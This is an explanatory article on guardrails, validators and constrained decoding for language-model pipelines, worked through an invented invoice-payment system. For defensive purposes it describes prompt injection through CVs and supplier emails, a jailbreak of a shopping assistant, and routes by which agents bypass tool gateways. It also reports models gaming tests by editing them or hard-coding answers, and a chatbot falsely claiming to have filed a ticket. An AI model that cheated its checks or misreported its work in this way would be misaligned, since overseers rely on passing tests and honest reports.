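# Guardrails and context limits for language models in pipelines

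## Pipelines of language models and the points where their behaviour can be limited

A large language model is a program that receives text and produces a continuation of it. Developers often split a task into steps, give some steps to language models and the others to ordinary software, and feed the output of each step into the next. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the simplest such arrangement as a chain in which each model call processes the output of the previous one and code checks the results in between. A chain like this is a *pipeline*. Each model call in it with its own job is a *component*. An *agent*, which is a model that runs in a loop, acting and reading the result until the job is done, is also a component.

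Pipelines go wrong when a component does something other than its job, such as outputting a number that appears in none of its documents or following an instruction from an unauthorised source. Developers have two kinds of remedy, guardrails and context limits. A *guardrail* is a check outside the component that can block, change or escalate its inputs or outputs, and the rule it enforces is its *policy*. A *context limit* restricts what the component can read.

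### Contexts and tool calls

A model in a pipeline has only its training and its *context* to work from. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) that go into the model when it generates output. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists the usual contents as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, outside data and the messages so far. The model receives all of this as a single sequence. A developer can mark where the instructions end and a document begins, but the marks are also tokens in that sequence.

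A model can send an email or move money only through the software around it. The model outputs a *tool call*, which is text in an agreed form that names a function and the values to run it with. The software parses this text and runs the function. The result usually goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. Ordinary code always handles the call before the function runs, and that code can block it.

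### An invoice pipeline

Take an invented company that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers and receives their invoices by email. Its pipeline has four steps:

1. Ordinary software collects each new email from the accounts mailbox and turns any attachment into text.
2. A language model, the *extractor*, reads that text and outputs the invoice fields: supplier, invoice number, purchase order number, total, currency and bank account.
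3. A second model, the *matcher*, compares the fields with the purchase order in the company's records. Code could compare the amounts. The model is there because the supplier's "hex bolts M8, 100 pcs" and the order's "M8 bolts (box)" are the same goods.
4. A third, the *payment agent*, makes one of two tool calls. It prepares a payment, which goes out with the next bank run, or it refers the case to a clerk. The clerk can type a note and send the case through again.

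The company's policy is to pay an invoice only if it names an open purchase order, its total does not exceed what remains on that order, and its bank account is already on file for the supplier. All other invoices go to the clerk.

### Why an instruction does not enforce a rule

The developer of the extractor would write a prompt such as "output these six fields and nothing else". Only this prompt makes the model an extractor. The same model can still draft contracts or answer questions about tax if it is given a different prompt.

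Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well a prompt confines a model to one job. They set up 21 single-purpose assistants, among them a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each had a system prompt that spelled out its role, what it must refuse and how to resist manipulation. The researchers then sent questions that belonged to the job, exam questions that had nothing to do with it, and the same exam questions reworded to look as if they belonged. The results in English for five of the models were:

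| Model | Questions within the job: answered | Unrelated questions: refused | Disguised unrelated questions: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may well do better. But the results vary widely, and the models that did poorly include the small, cheap kind that a developer might choose for a narrow step. Lei and colleagues also tried adding a sentence after each user message that pointed the model back to its system prompt. This raised the share of disguised questions that Llama-3.3 refused from 4% to 85%, with almost no loss of performance on its intended task. The same sentence raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals from 37% to 94%,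 but the share of questions it answered among those it was supposed to answer fell from 97% to 57%. So wording has a large effect, and the developer cannot know its size or side effects without measuring them.

The reason lies in how generation works. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

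The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. An instruction earlier in the sequence changes the scores and can make a forbidden token very unlikely, but it cannot rule the token out, because the exponential of a finite score is never zero. Always picking the most likely token (temperature zero) does not guarantee compliance either, because that token may be forbidden.

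In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which a value typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers closed it with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting values as commands. A language model has no equivalent protection because it only predicts the next token and makes no distinction between instructions and data.

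Models also break rules when nobody is attacking them, and they do so more often as the number of rules grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models at temperature zero with one to twelve rules at a time and checked every answer by code. On average, the models followed a single rule about 71% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, satisfied all its rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models reached that point at three or fewer. Asking for a plan first did not help, while retries and self-correction let models handle one or two more rules. The rules were artificial (avoid a certain letter, write exactly three paragraphs), so there is no reason to expect an extractor to fail at these rates. The rise in failures as rules are added probably carries over better than the rates themselves.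 Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent of one another, so the chance of satisfying every rule is roughly the product of the chances of satisfying each one.

Models can also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In a diagnostic in *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 89% of the active rules at the first turn of a conversation and 65% at the eighth. A system prompt that asked the model to write out the current rules before each answer made the results worse. These results come from a single small model. Long-running agents can lose instructions in a different way, when the context fills up and the software replaces older text with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines the side constraints that these summaries drop, and sorts them into rules about permitted actions, disclosure of information, the process to follow, preferences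 between equally good options, and the form of the output. A summary can easily leave out a rule such as "Never quote one supplier's prices to another", and the rule then has no influence on the model.

Prompts are still useful, because they are the easiest limit to add and prevent much of the unwanted behaviour in ordinary use. But a developer who wants the payment agent *never* to pay an unknown bank account needs a limit outside the model.

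### Where a limit can sit

An email passing through the invoice pipeline offers five places for one.

The first point is the input. Before the extractor runs, software can compare the sender's address with the supplier list, or pass the email to a *classifier*, a model that scores a text for a property such as harmfulness and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A classifier can let a forbidden item through (a *miss*) or stop a permitted one (a *false block*), such as a genuine invoice whose cover letter resembles an attack. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, reported both kinds of error for a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA. With a model checking both the requests to GPT-3.5 and its replies, the system blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, against 93% without the checks, and 2% of helpful ones. They advised against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

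A developer also chooses what text the component receives. The extractor could receive the whole correspondence with a supplier, or a single email. *Context isolation* means running a component in a fresh context that holds only what the developer gave it. If the extractor's context never contained another supplier's prices, no wording in an email can get it to reveal them.

Some limits apply while the model is generating its output. The developer writes a *schema*, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values an output must have. In *constrained decoding*, software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero at each step. If the schema requires a number for the total, the extractor cannot put a paragraph there, but it can still put the wrong number.

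A *validator*, a guardrail written as ordinary code, can test the finished output against a stated rule, such as "the line items add up to the total" or "the company has not already paid this invoice number". If the rule concerns meaning, a classifier can check the output.

The last point where behaviour can be limited is the action. After the payment agent outputs a tool call, and before the accounting system runs it, code can compare the bank account in the call with the one on record for the supplier. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent also has only the two tools its job requires and none for editing supplier records.

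A limit applies only to what passes through the point where it is placed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's output can take effect on a computer system and worked out which of them different controls would catch. A basic gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tool servers, is guaranteed to check only one of the 15, because an agent can also start programs or open network connections that bypass it. Five routes escape every control placed above the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of this is analysis, as their experiments covered four of the routes. In the invoice example, if a developer gave the payment agent a general tool for running code, a check on the payment tool would miss any payment that the code created.

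Tools for limiting models at these points appeared over several years. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) surveys the early ones, including Guardrails AI, a library of validators, and NeMo Guardrails, whose programmable rails steer a conversation along paths the developer wrote in advance. Guard models such as Llama Guard, which are classifiers that only screen text, came next. Systems that limit agents followed, such as Progent, which Toyoda and colleagues describe as checking each tool call's name and arguments against written rules.

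### Mistakes, malicious users and strangers' text

Which of these limits helps depends on where the trouble comes from.

Many errors come from the model alone. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* describes a man who asked Facebook's support chatbot to escalate a payment problem. The chatbot told him it had done so and gave him a case number, but when he pressed it later, it said the number was fake. A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but invented reference numbers are a common error. In the invoice pipeline, the extractor might read the European "1.250,00" as 1.25, or fill in a purchase order number where the invoice gives none. Schemas, validators and comparison with the company's own records work well against such errors because nobody is aiming them at gaps in the checks. These checks miss plausible errors, such as a wrong total that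 happens to be below the order's limit.

A malicious user is harder to guard against, because they can see what fails and try again. A *jailbreak* is a prompt a user writes to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 users got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to produce material unrelated to shopping. In one exchange it refused to help find an item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. (Two similar viral stories, about McDonald's and Chipotle, appear to be fabricated.) In the invoice pipeline, the user is the clerk, whose note goes into the context. A dishonest clerk could write a note that argues for paying a friend's account. The pipeline can't exclude the note, because clerks are allowed to send them. Classifiers on the input and output catch some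 attempts. Checks on the action matter more, because they can limit the clerk to what a clerk may authorise, however persuasive the note is.

The remaining source is *untrusted text*, meaning text by someone with no authority to instruct the system. *Prompt injection* is text in a component's context that makes it depart from the instructions of its operator or user. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Usage of the term varies, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attacks by both users and third parties. The distinction still matters because users may instruct the system in some things, while third parties have no such authority. Even honest suppliers write sentences that look like instructions.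 "Please use our new bank details below" is a routine line in business email, and a fraudster would write the same thing.

Classifiers on incoming email reduce the number of injections that get through, but both sources expect some to succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they run on the current kind of language model. David C recommends focusing on safeguards that constrain actions and contain no language model. The design patterns also separate the component that reads strangers' text from the one that can act. Their principle is that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

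An invoice pipeline cannot follow that principle fully, because the email's purpose is to cause a payment. It can, however, fix the terms of the payment where the email cannot change them. Suppose code checks the order, the amount and the bank account against the company's own records before any payment goes into the bank run. An email that took complete control of the payment agent could then, at worst, make it pay a real supplier too early or too much, up to what remains on an open order. It could also make the agent refer the case to the clerk with a convincing story.

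## Checking finished outputs, and which rules can be enforced exactly

Because a validator is ordinary code, it returns the same result for the same output every time, and it takes almost no compute compared with a model call. It can only check rules that someone has managed to write as code. Some of the rules in the invoice pipeline are easy to write this way, but there are others that nobody knows how to turn into code.

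### From text to verdict

Suppose the extractor returns its fields as JSON, a text format for named values, and the developer has added the invoice's line items to the six original fields. A validator for this output would work in five stages:

1. It parses the text, which means turning it into a data structure. Parsing fails if the model leaves out a bracket or puts a sentence of explanation in front of the data.
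2. It compares the data with the schema. Every required field must be present, the total must be a number, and the currency must be one the company uses.
3. It tests text fields against patterns. This company's order numbers consist of "PO" and six digits. International bank account numbers contain two check digits, so a short calculation exposes any single misread digit.
4. It looks values up in the company's records. The order must exist, be open and belong to this supplier, and the bank account must be on file.
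5. It applies business rules that relate values to each other. The line items must add up to the total, and the total must not exceed what remains on the order.

Code can test exactly whether a total equals the sum of its lines by adding the lines in whole cents and comparing two integers. The test can still pass when the extracted numbers are wrong. On an invoice with a single line, for example, the extractor can misread "1.250,00" as 1.25 in both the line and the total, and the two will still match.

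Suppose the payment agent writes a short summary for the clerk whenever it refers a case, and the developer wants the summary to be faithful to the email. Code can test something close to this, such as whether every amount in the summary also appears in the email. But a summary saying the supplier requested 1,250 euros would pass that test even if the supplier was acknowledging a payment of that amount.

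### Responses to a failed check

When a check fails, the software around the component can *block* the output, so nothing goes further down the pipeline. It can *repair* the output with more code, for example by rewriting a date in the format the accounting system expects. It can *ask again* by calling the model once more, with or without an explanation of what went wrong. Or it can *refer* the case to a person.

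Code can safely repair an output only if there is a single correct repair. Amit Verma's *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes a pipeline whose identifiers had to begin with a letter. For a company named after its street address, a model returned "888_7th_avenue". The identifier "building_888_7th_avenue" would pass, but so would many others, and the code cannot determine which one the task needs.

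Asking again helps if the model made a mistake that it may not repeat, but not if the fault is in the invoice. If a supplier has left out the order number, the records check should fail however often the extractor reads the email, and the case should go to the clerk.

Verma tested validation with retries on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in a three-step question-answering pipeline. The prompt contained the schema, and a validation library called Pydantic checked each answer. If an answer failed, the software returned it to the model with the error message, up to three times. On the first attempt, 75.7% of answers passed. With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Verma checked only whether answers had the required form, not whether they were correct.

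One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. None of its 475 first answers passed, because it wrapped every one in the marks that format text as a code block, and the parser rejected them. Across all models, stripping the marks was enough to fix only 48.0% of the wrapped answers. The rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit. The error message left out these other violations because parsing had failed before the later stages ran. In the study, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only a parsing error when the content was also invalid. Verma suggests stripping the marks, validating what is inside, and building the message from that result, but he did not test this.

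Some failures occurred because the limits were too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma tested the same 178 outputs against looser limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. A developer who sets a limit without looking at typical outputs will pay for retries that fix nothing important.

### How much of a policy code can test

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a realistic policy can be enforced in code. They reviewed the rules for three test agents: a customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an agent that works with medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules governing the agents' behaviour. For 88 of those 93, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket is the person who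 holds it.

The rules that code could not enforce fell into four groups:

- rules about tone and manner, such as staying neutral;
- rules against stating anything that neither the user nor a tool supplied;
- rules about the order of steps in a conversation;
- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

A developer can sometimes replace one of these with a rule that code can test. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it also blocks the tool for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back". Hong and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering decision about cost and remaining risk.

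The 74% figure describes agents with clearly written rules, which most agents lack. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent no rules at all and 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The share of rules that code could enforce was lowest for the medical policy, which language models wrote, at 34 of 57. However, the researchers considered only six kinds of check, so they regard 74% as a lower bound.

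### When an exact guard exists

Whether better programming could close the remaining gap is partly a mathematical question. In the preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out which policies a guard could ever enforce without error.

The analysis treats a language model as a program that takes a prompt and a series of random choices and returns an output. The model is *full* if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and some random choices. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is any algorithm, possibly itself a language model, that looks at the prompt and the output and then blocks or passes the output. An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything, so the difficulty is meeting both at once.

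They prove that an exact guard for a full model exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any string and in finitely many steps, whether the policy forbids it.

If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a string, an exact guard can run it on each output. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain string. They run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another, in a fixed order, until it outputs that string. The search always ends because a full model can output every string. They then give the guard the string and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is the answer. The search and the guard together are an algorithm that decides the policy, so no exact guard can exist if no algorithm can decide the policy.

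Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could put the right answers for those strings in a table, and the guard and table together would be an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that catches every violation must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable, because a program can search the output for each one. So are the checks in the five-stage invoice validator, given the company's records. A policy about what a program will do when run is undecidable in general. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If we add a command that deletes a file to the end of a program that only calculates, the new program deletes the file exactly when the calculation stops. An algorithm that could always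 tell whether a program deletes a file would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. A policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones is also undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The theorem does not settle whether a summary's faithfulness can be enforced exactly, because "faithful" does not yet define a set of strings. Amer and colleagues point out that somebody must first specify a policy, and that the specification determines whether exact enforcement is possible. For example, "every amount in the summary occurs in the email" is decidable. The practical obstacle is that nobody has written a specification that captures everything a careful clerk means by "faithful".

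The assumptions also matter. A real model that stops at a length limit is not full, because it has finitely many possible outputs. The forbidden ones therefore form a finite list, and an exact guard exists in principle. That list can be enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 outputs of ten tokens. Amer and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can construct these guards from the length limit. They do not claim that any particular system lacks an exact guard, or that one would take a lot of computation.

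The theorem also sets no lower bound on the average error. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still almost never be wrong in use, if those strings almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show this by constructing a guard for any expected mix of outputs. They choose a finite set that covers nearly all of the mix, and the guard passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else. It never passes a forbidden output, and a large enough set makes its false blocks as rare as the developer likes. Someone would still have to determine which outputs in the set are permitted.

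A guard with a low average error can still allow large losses when attackers choose the input. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, whatever the guard's average error in ordinary use. Suppose one supplier email in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, one fraudulent email in five gets through, and each success costs the company 10,000 euros. The expected loss is then at least 2 euros per email, or 20,000 euros over 10,000 emails, even if the guard handles every honest email correctly.

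### Watching actions as they happen

A guard that reads a program has to predict what the program will do, while a *monitor* watches it run, sees each action just before it happens, and can stop it. Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden.

That condition is often easy to meet. In the file-deletion example, a guard would have to solve Turing's problem, but the monitor can wait until the program is about to delete the file and stop it then, without having to determine whether the calculation will end. It prevents every deletion and never interrupts a program that would not have deleted anything. For this to work, the developer must be able to list the harmful actions, and the monitor must see every action and be able to stop each one.

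In the invoice pipeline, code can compare the bank account in every payment call with the supplier's file. This check is an exact monitor for the rule "pay only accounts on file" unless a payment can reach the bank by another route. Toyoda and colleagues' count of the routes around a gateway shows how easily that can happen.

Monitors lose this advantage when the policy forbids sending certain texts. Suppose the payment agent can also email suppliers, and the policy forbids misleading them. Sending an email is an ordinary action, so the monitor has to judge the text before it goes out. If the policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly either.

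Enforcing a policy exactly also doesn't make it a good policy. Amer and colleagues stress that complying with a policy is different from being safe, and that blocking has its own downsides. A fraudster who got an account onto the supplier's file last year will pass the account check every time. The check on summaries can also do harm. If every number in a summary must occur in the email, the payment agent cannot warn the clerk that the account on file ends in 4471 and the one in the email does not.

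### Writing rules about meaning as error rates

For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing the word "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and naming who reviews the cases that go wrong. They present this as advice. Their theorems show that errors exist, but the people who write the policy still choose which errors to accept.

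For the summaries in the invoice pipeline, such a policy might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- In a random sample of last month's summaries, at most 1 in 100 contains a claim that the email does not support, in the judgement of a clerk who has read both.
- The check blocks at most 3 in 100 faithful summaries.
- Testers who write their own emails and try to cause a false summary succeed in at most 1 attempt in 20.
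- The head of accounts reads the reported errors every week and can switch the summaries off.

A company can test whether it meets this policy, but it could not test "summaries must always be faithful". If the clerk reads 299 random summaries and finds none unfaithful, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of unfaithful summaries is below 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the clerk finds one unfaithful summary, the sample has to contain 473 summaries for the same confidence. The result holds for the emails and model version tested, so a new model or a new group of suppliers requires a new sample. A second language model could read far more summaries than a clerk, but it would make errors of its own.

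One error in 100 can be too many when a single error can be very expensive. For such cases, Amer and colleagues suggest looking for exact enforcement elsewhere in the system. For example, an unfaithful summary could persuade the clerk to approve a payment to a stranger's account. If code checks the account after the clerk approves, it blocks the payment and only the clerk's time is wasted.

### The arithmetic of asking again

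An error rate should describe what a step finally delivers, including any retries. Suppose the extractor reads an invoice correctly 90% of the time, and the validator accepts 98% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 invoices, the extractor gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The validator accepts 882 of the right outputs and 30 of the wrong ones, so 96.7% of the 912 accepted outputs are right. The validator rejects the other 88.

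The software can ask the model again after each rejection until an output passes. If the tries are independent, the same share of passing outputs is right in every round, so 96.7% of the outputs that eventually pass are right.

| | Right output delivered | Wrong output delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Validator, one try | 88.2% | 3.0% | 8.8% |
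| Validator, retries until acceptance | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |

Retries look cheap here. They turn the 8.8% of invoices with no output into 8.5 points of right outputs and 0.3 points of wrong ones, for an average of 1.1 calls per invoice. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the validator accepts right outputs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of wrong outputs after retries is

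(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The increase in wrong outputs from retrying grows quickly as the model gets weaker. If the extractor were right only half the time, a single try would deliver a wrong output in 15.0% of runs, and retrying until an output is accepted would do so in 23.4%.

The independence assumption is also generous. In practice a model is usually right about most invoices and keeps failing on a few, such as poor scans. Suppose the extractor always reads 90% of invoices correctly and never reads the other 10% correctly, but makes a different mistake each time. The average accuracy is still 90%. One try still delivers a wrong output in 3.0% of runs. Two tries deliver one in 5.1%, three in 6.6%, and retrying until acceptance in the full 10%, because every bad invoice eventually produces a mistake that the validator accepts. At that point the validator has prevented nothing. (If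 the extractor repeats the same mistake each time, a validator written as code repeats its verdict, and retries change nothing.)

A developer can find out which case applies by running the extractor several times on invoices with known answers. Until then, it is safer to allow only a few retries and then refer the invoice to the clerk.

### What the model should see on the next try

When an output fails a check, software can repeat the original request as it was, or add the failed output, the error message, or both to it. Tools that write computer code usually add both, which developers call a repair loop. Several studies from 2026 compared repair loops with repeating the original request.

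Yuvraj Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave 378 short programming tasks to three sizes of one small coding model, with up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. The smallest size solved 56.6% of the tasks on the first attempt. With retries, it reached 74.9% when each one repeated only the original request, and 68.8% when each one included the failed program and the test results. The middle size also did better with fresh requests, and the two methods performed about equally for the largest. Including details of the failed test gave no measurable improvement over just saying that the program was wrong. Verma attributes these results to the models staying close to the text in their prompts. When the prompt included their failed program, they produced a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% with fresh requests. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026)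 also found that small code models did worse when given their bare failing code again, but cautions that distraction or the longer prompt could produce the same pattern.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a similar comparison on mathematical proofs, where a program called Lean checks every step. Lean does not accept wrong proofs, so their results separate the effect of retrying from the effect of a validator that accepts wrong answers. Each model had four tries at every problem.

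| What the retry contained | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 problems |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and an instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The same, with a failure notice and the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and Lean's error message | 40 | 12 |

The error message undid most of the damage for Qwen, mainly on proofs written in an outdated version of Lean's language, but did nothing for DeepSeek-Prover. Feedback showed no clear advantage over asking again in any condition. Repair also needed much longer prompts in runs of up to 64 attempts. A Qwen prompt with the accumulated history averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh request.

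But some error messages help a lot. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two models on 50 small text-adventure games. The model submits a plan of up to four commands, and a validator executes it. They varied the message that followed a failed plan, with a limit of four calls, and counted how many games each model won.

| Content of the message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
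|---|---|---|
| The validator's original error | 28% | 16% |
| Position of the bad command, and the command itself | 36% | 18% |
| The same, with a list of possible commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, with a list of possible commands, as named fields | 72% | 58% |

Telling the model which commands the game would accept at that point more than doubled its success, while telling it where it went wrong achieved little. Ray and Goyal did not compare this feedback with fresh requests, so their results do not contradict the studies in which fresh requests did as well or better. The content of the feedback probably explains the difference. A list of possible commands gives the model facts it cannot otherwise see, whereas a failed test often shows little more than that the program is wrong. The Qwen result fits this explanation, because an error about outdated syntax also gives the model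 a fact it was missing. But all the models in these studies are small or mid-sized, and larger ones may make better use of feedback.

Each further retry tends to help less. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four published programming tools and a plain chat loop, with up to ten repair steps each. The first three or four steps brought most of the gain, and after five to seven steps the gain was close to zero. In a tool that translates code between languages, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 31.7% and the second by only 1.5%. If errors cluster on a few hard inputs, late retries therefore add almost no right outputs but still add wrong ones.

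For the extractor, these findings favour leaving the failed output out of the retry, adding a fact only if the model lacks it, and stopping after two or three tries.

### When retries teach the test and not the aim

A list of acceptable answers works well in a text adventure because the validator tests for the real goal, a plan that wins the game. In the invoice pipeline, the developer wants the order number printed on the invoice, and passing the records check doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the printed number does not exist in the records, and the error message lists the supplier's three open orders. The extractor can then pass by choosing one of them instead of returning the printed number.

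Even a small effect of this sort increases the share of runs that deliver a wrong output. For the extractor that always fails on 10% of invoices, two tries with a plain retry deliver a wrong output in 5.1% of runs. If the error message raises the chance that a wrong output passes on the second try from 30% to 60%, this rises to 7.2%.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models satisfy a test at the expense of the task. The researchers altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. Any solution that passed the altered tests therefore violated the instructions and counted as cheating. On tasks drawn from real software projects, with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test's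 input and returned the expected answer for that input alone.

On average across the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the altered ones from 33% to 38%. The altered tasks are extreme because no honest solution can pass them, but an extractor is in much the same position when an invoice has no order number.

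Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored that performance and stopped the editing, but not the other ways of cheating. Stricter wording helped some models much more than others. On short programming puzzles, it cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1%, but reduced cheating by o3, an older OpenAI model, only to 33%. The researchers also gave the models a phrase they could submit to hand the task to a person. On the tasks from real projects, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

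Better feedback doesn't help with errors that the validator doesn't test for. In a side experiment, Ray and Goyal limited the validator to one test per programming task and used the full set for the final score. Qwen passed the validator's test on the first try in all 15 tasks, so the loop never triggered a repair, even though one of the programs was wrong.

Several of these remedies carry over to the extractor. Its error messages can point to the field that failed without listing the values that would pass. The order check can also require that the order number appear in the email's text, so that a number taken only from the company's records fails. The extractor also needs a valid way to report that an invoice has no order number, which a schema that requires one doesn't allow. If the schema accepts "not stated" and code sends those cases straight to the clerk, the extractor can answer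 truthfully and pass the check on the first try.

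## Restricting the form of an output while it is being generated

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing malformed output by removing the tokens that would break the required format, whereas a validator can only reject the output after it is written. Several model companies offer constrained decoding under names such as "structured outputs", and common tools for running open models include it. But removing tokens also changes how often the model picks each of the others, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the answers worse.

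### How a schema becomes a set of allowed tokens

Suppose the invoice schema requires the currency to be EUR, GBP or USD. Before generation, software translates the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. During generation, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser uses the grammar and the text so far to determine which tokens may come next. It allows a token only if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token, so a valid ending always exists.

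When the extractor reaches the currency, the software allows only tokens that begin one of the three codes, such as "EUR", "E" or "US". If the model picks "E", only tokens that continue "EUR" remain. One of these might contain "UR", the closing quotation mark and the comma after it. Because tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar one to one, the software has to work out which tokens can spell which parts of the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that does this analysis in advance, which keeps the work at each step small.

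The software then sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, a step called *masking*. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a masked token cannot occur, whereas a token that a prompt forbids still can. The probabilities of the remaining tokens rise proportionally to add up to one.

Masking requires the model's scores at every step. Developers who run an open model have these scores, but those who use a company's model over the internet usually depend on the masking the company provides.

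### The new probability of an output

Suppose the matcher must return one word, and each word is a single token:

| Next token | Probability without masking | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|
| reject | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| approve | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| refer | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| any other text | 0.2 | 0 |

The three allowed words have a combined probability of 0.8, which is the *allowed mass* at this step. Masking divides each allowed word's probability by 0.8.

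The same division happens at every step of a longer output. If an output y has n tokens and is valid, its probability with masking is

q(y) = p(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ),

where p(y) is its probability without masking and mᵢ is the allowed mass at step i. For an invalid output, q(y) is zero. Since no allowed mass exceeds 1, masking never makes a valid output less likely.

Suppose the scan is illegible, and the right answer is "unreadable", which would tell the clerk to ask the supplier for a new copy. The model puts 0.90 on that word, 0.05 on "reject", 0.03 on "approve" and 0.02 on "refer". If the schema has no value "unreadable", the allowed values total only 0.1, and masking rescales their probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The matcher then approves 30% of such invoices. Its output fits the schema but is wrong, and it doesn't show that the model had put 0.90 on "unreadable".

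A developer who controls the decoder can record the allowed mass and refer cases where it is low for review. But a low mass may not indicate a problem. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that the allowed mass was near zero for the opening tokens of a short JSON answer because the model would otherwise have begun with a phrase such as "Ok". A low mass at the token that holds the value is therefore a better warning than a low mass at the brackets around it.

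### Masking compared with retrying

A developer could also let the model write freely and ask again until an output is valid. This gives different results from masking, even with the same model and prompt.

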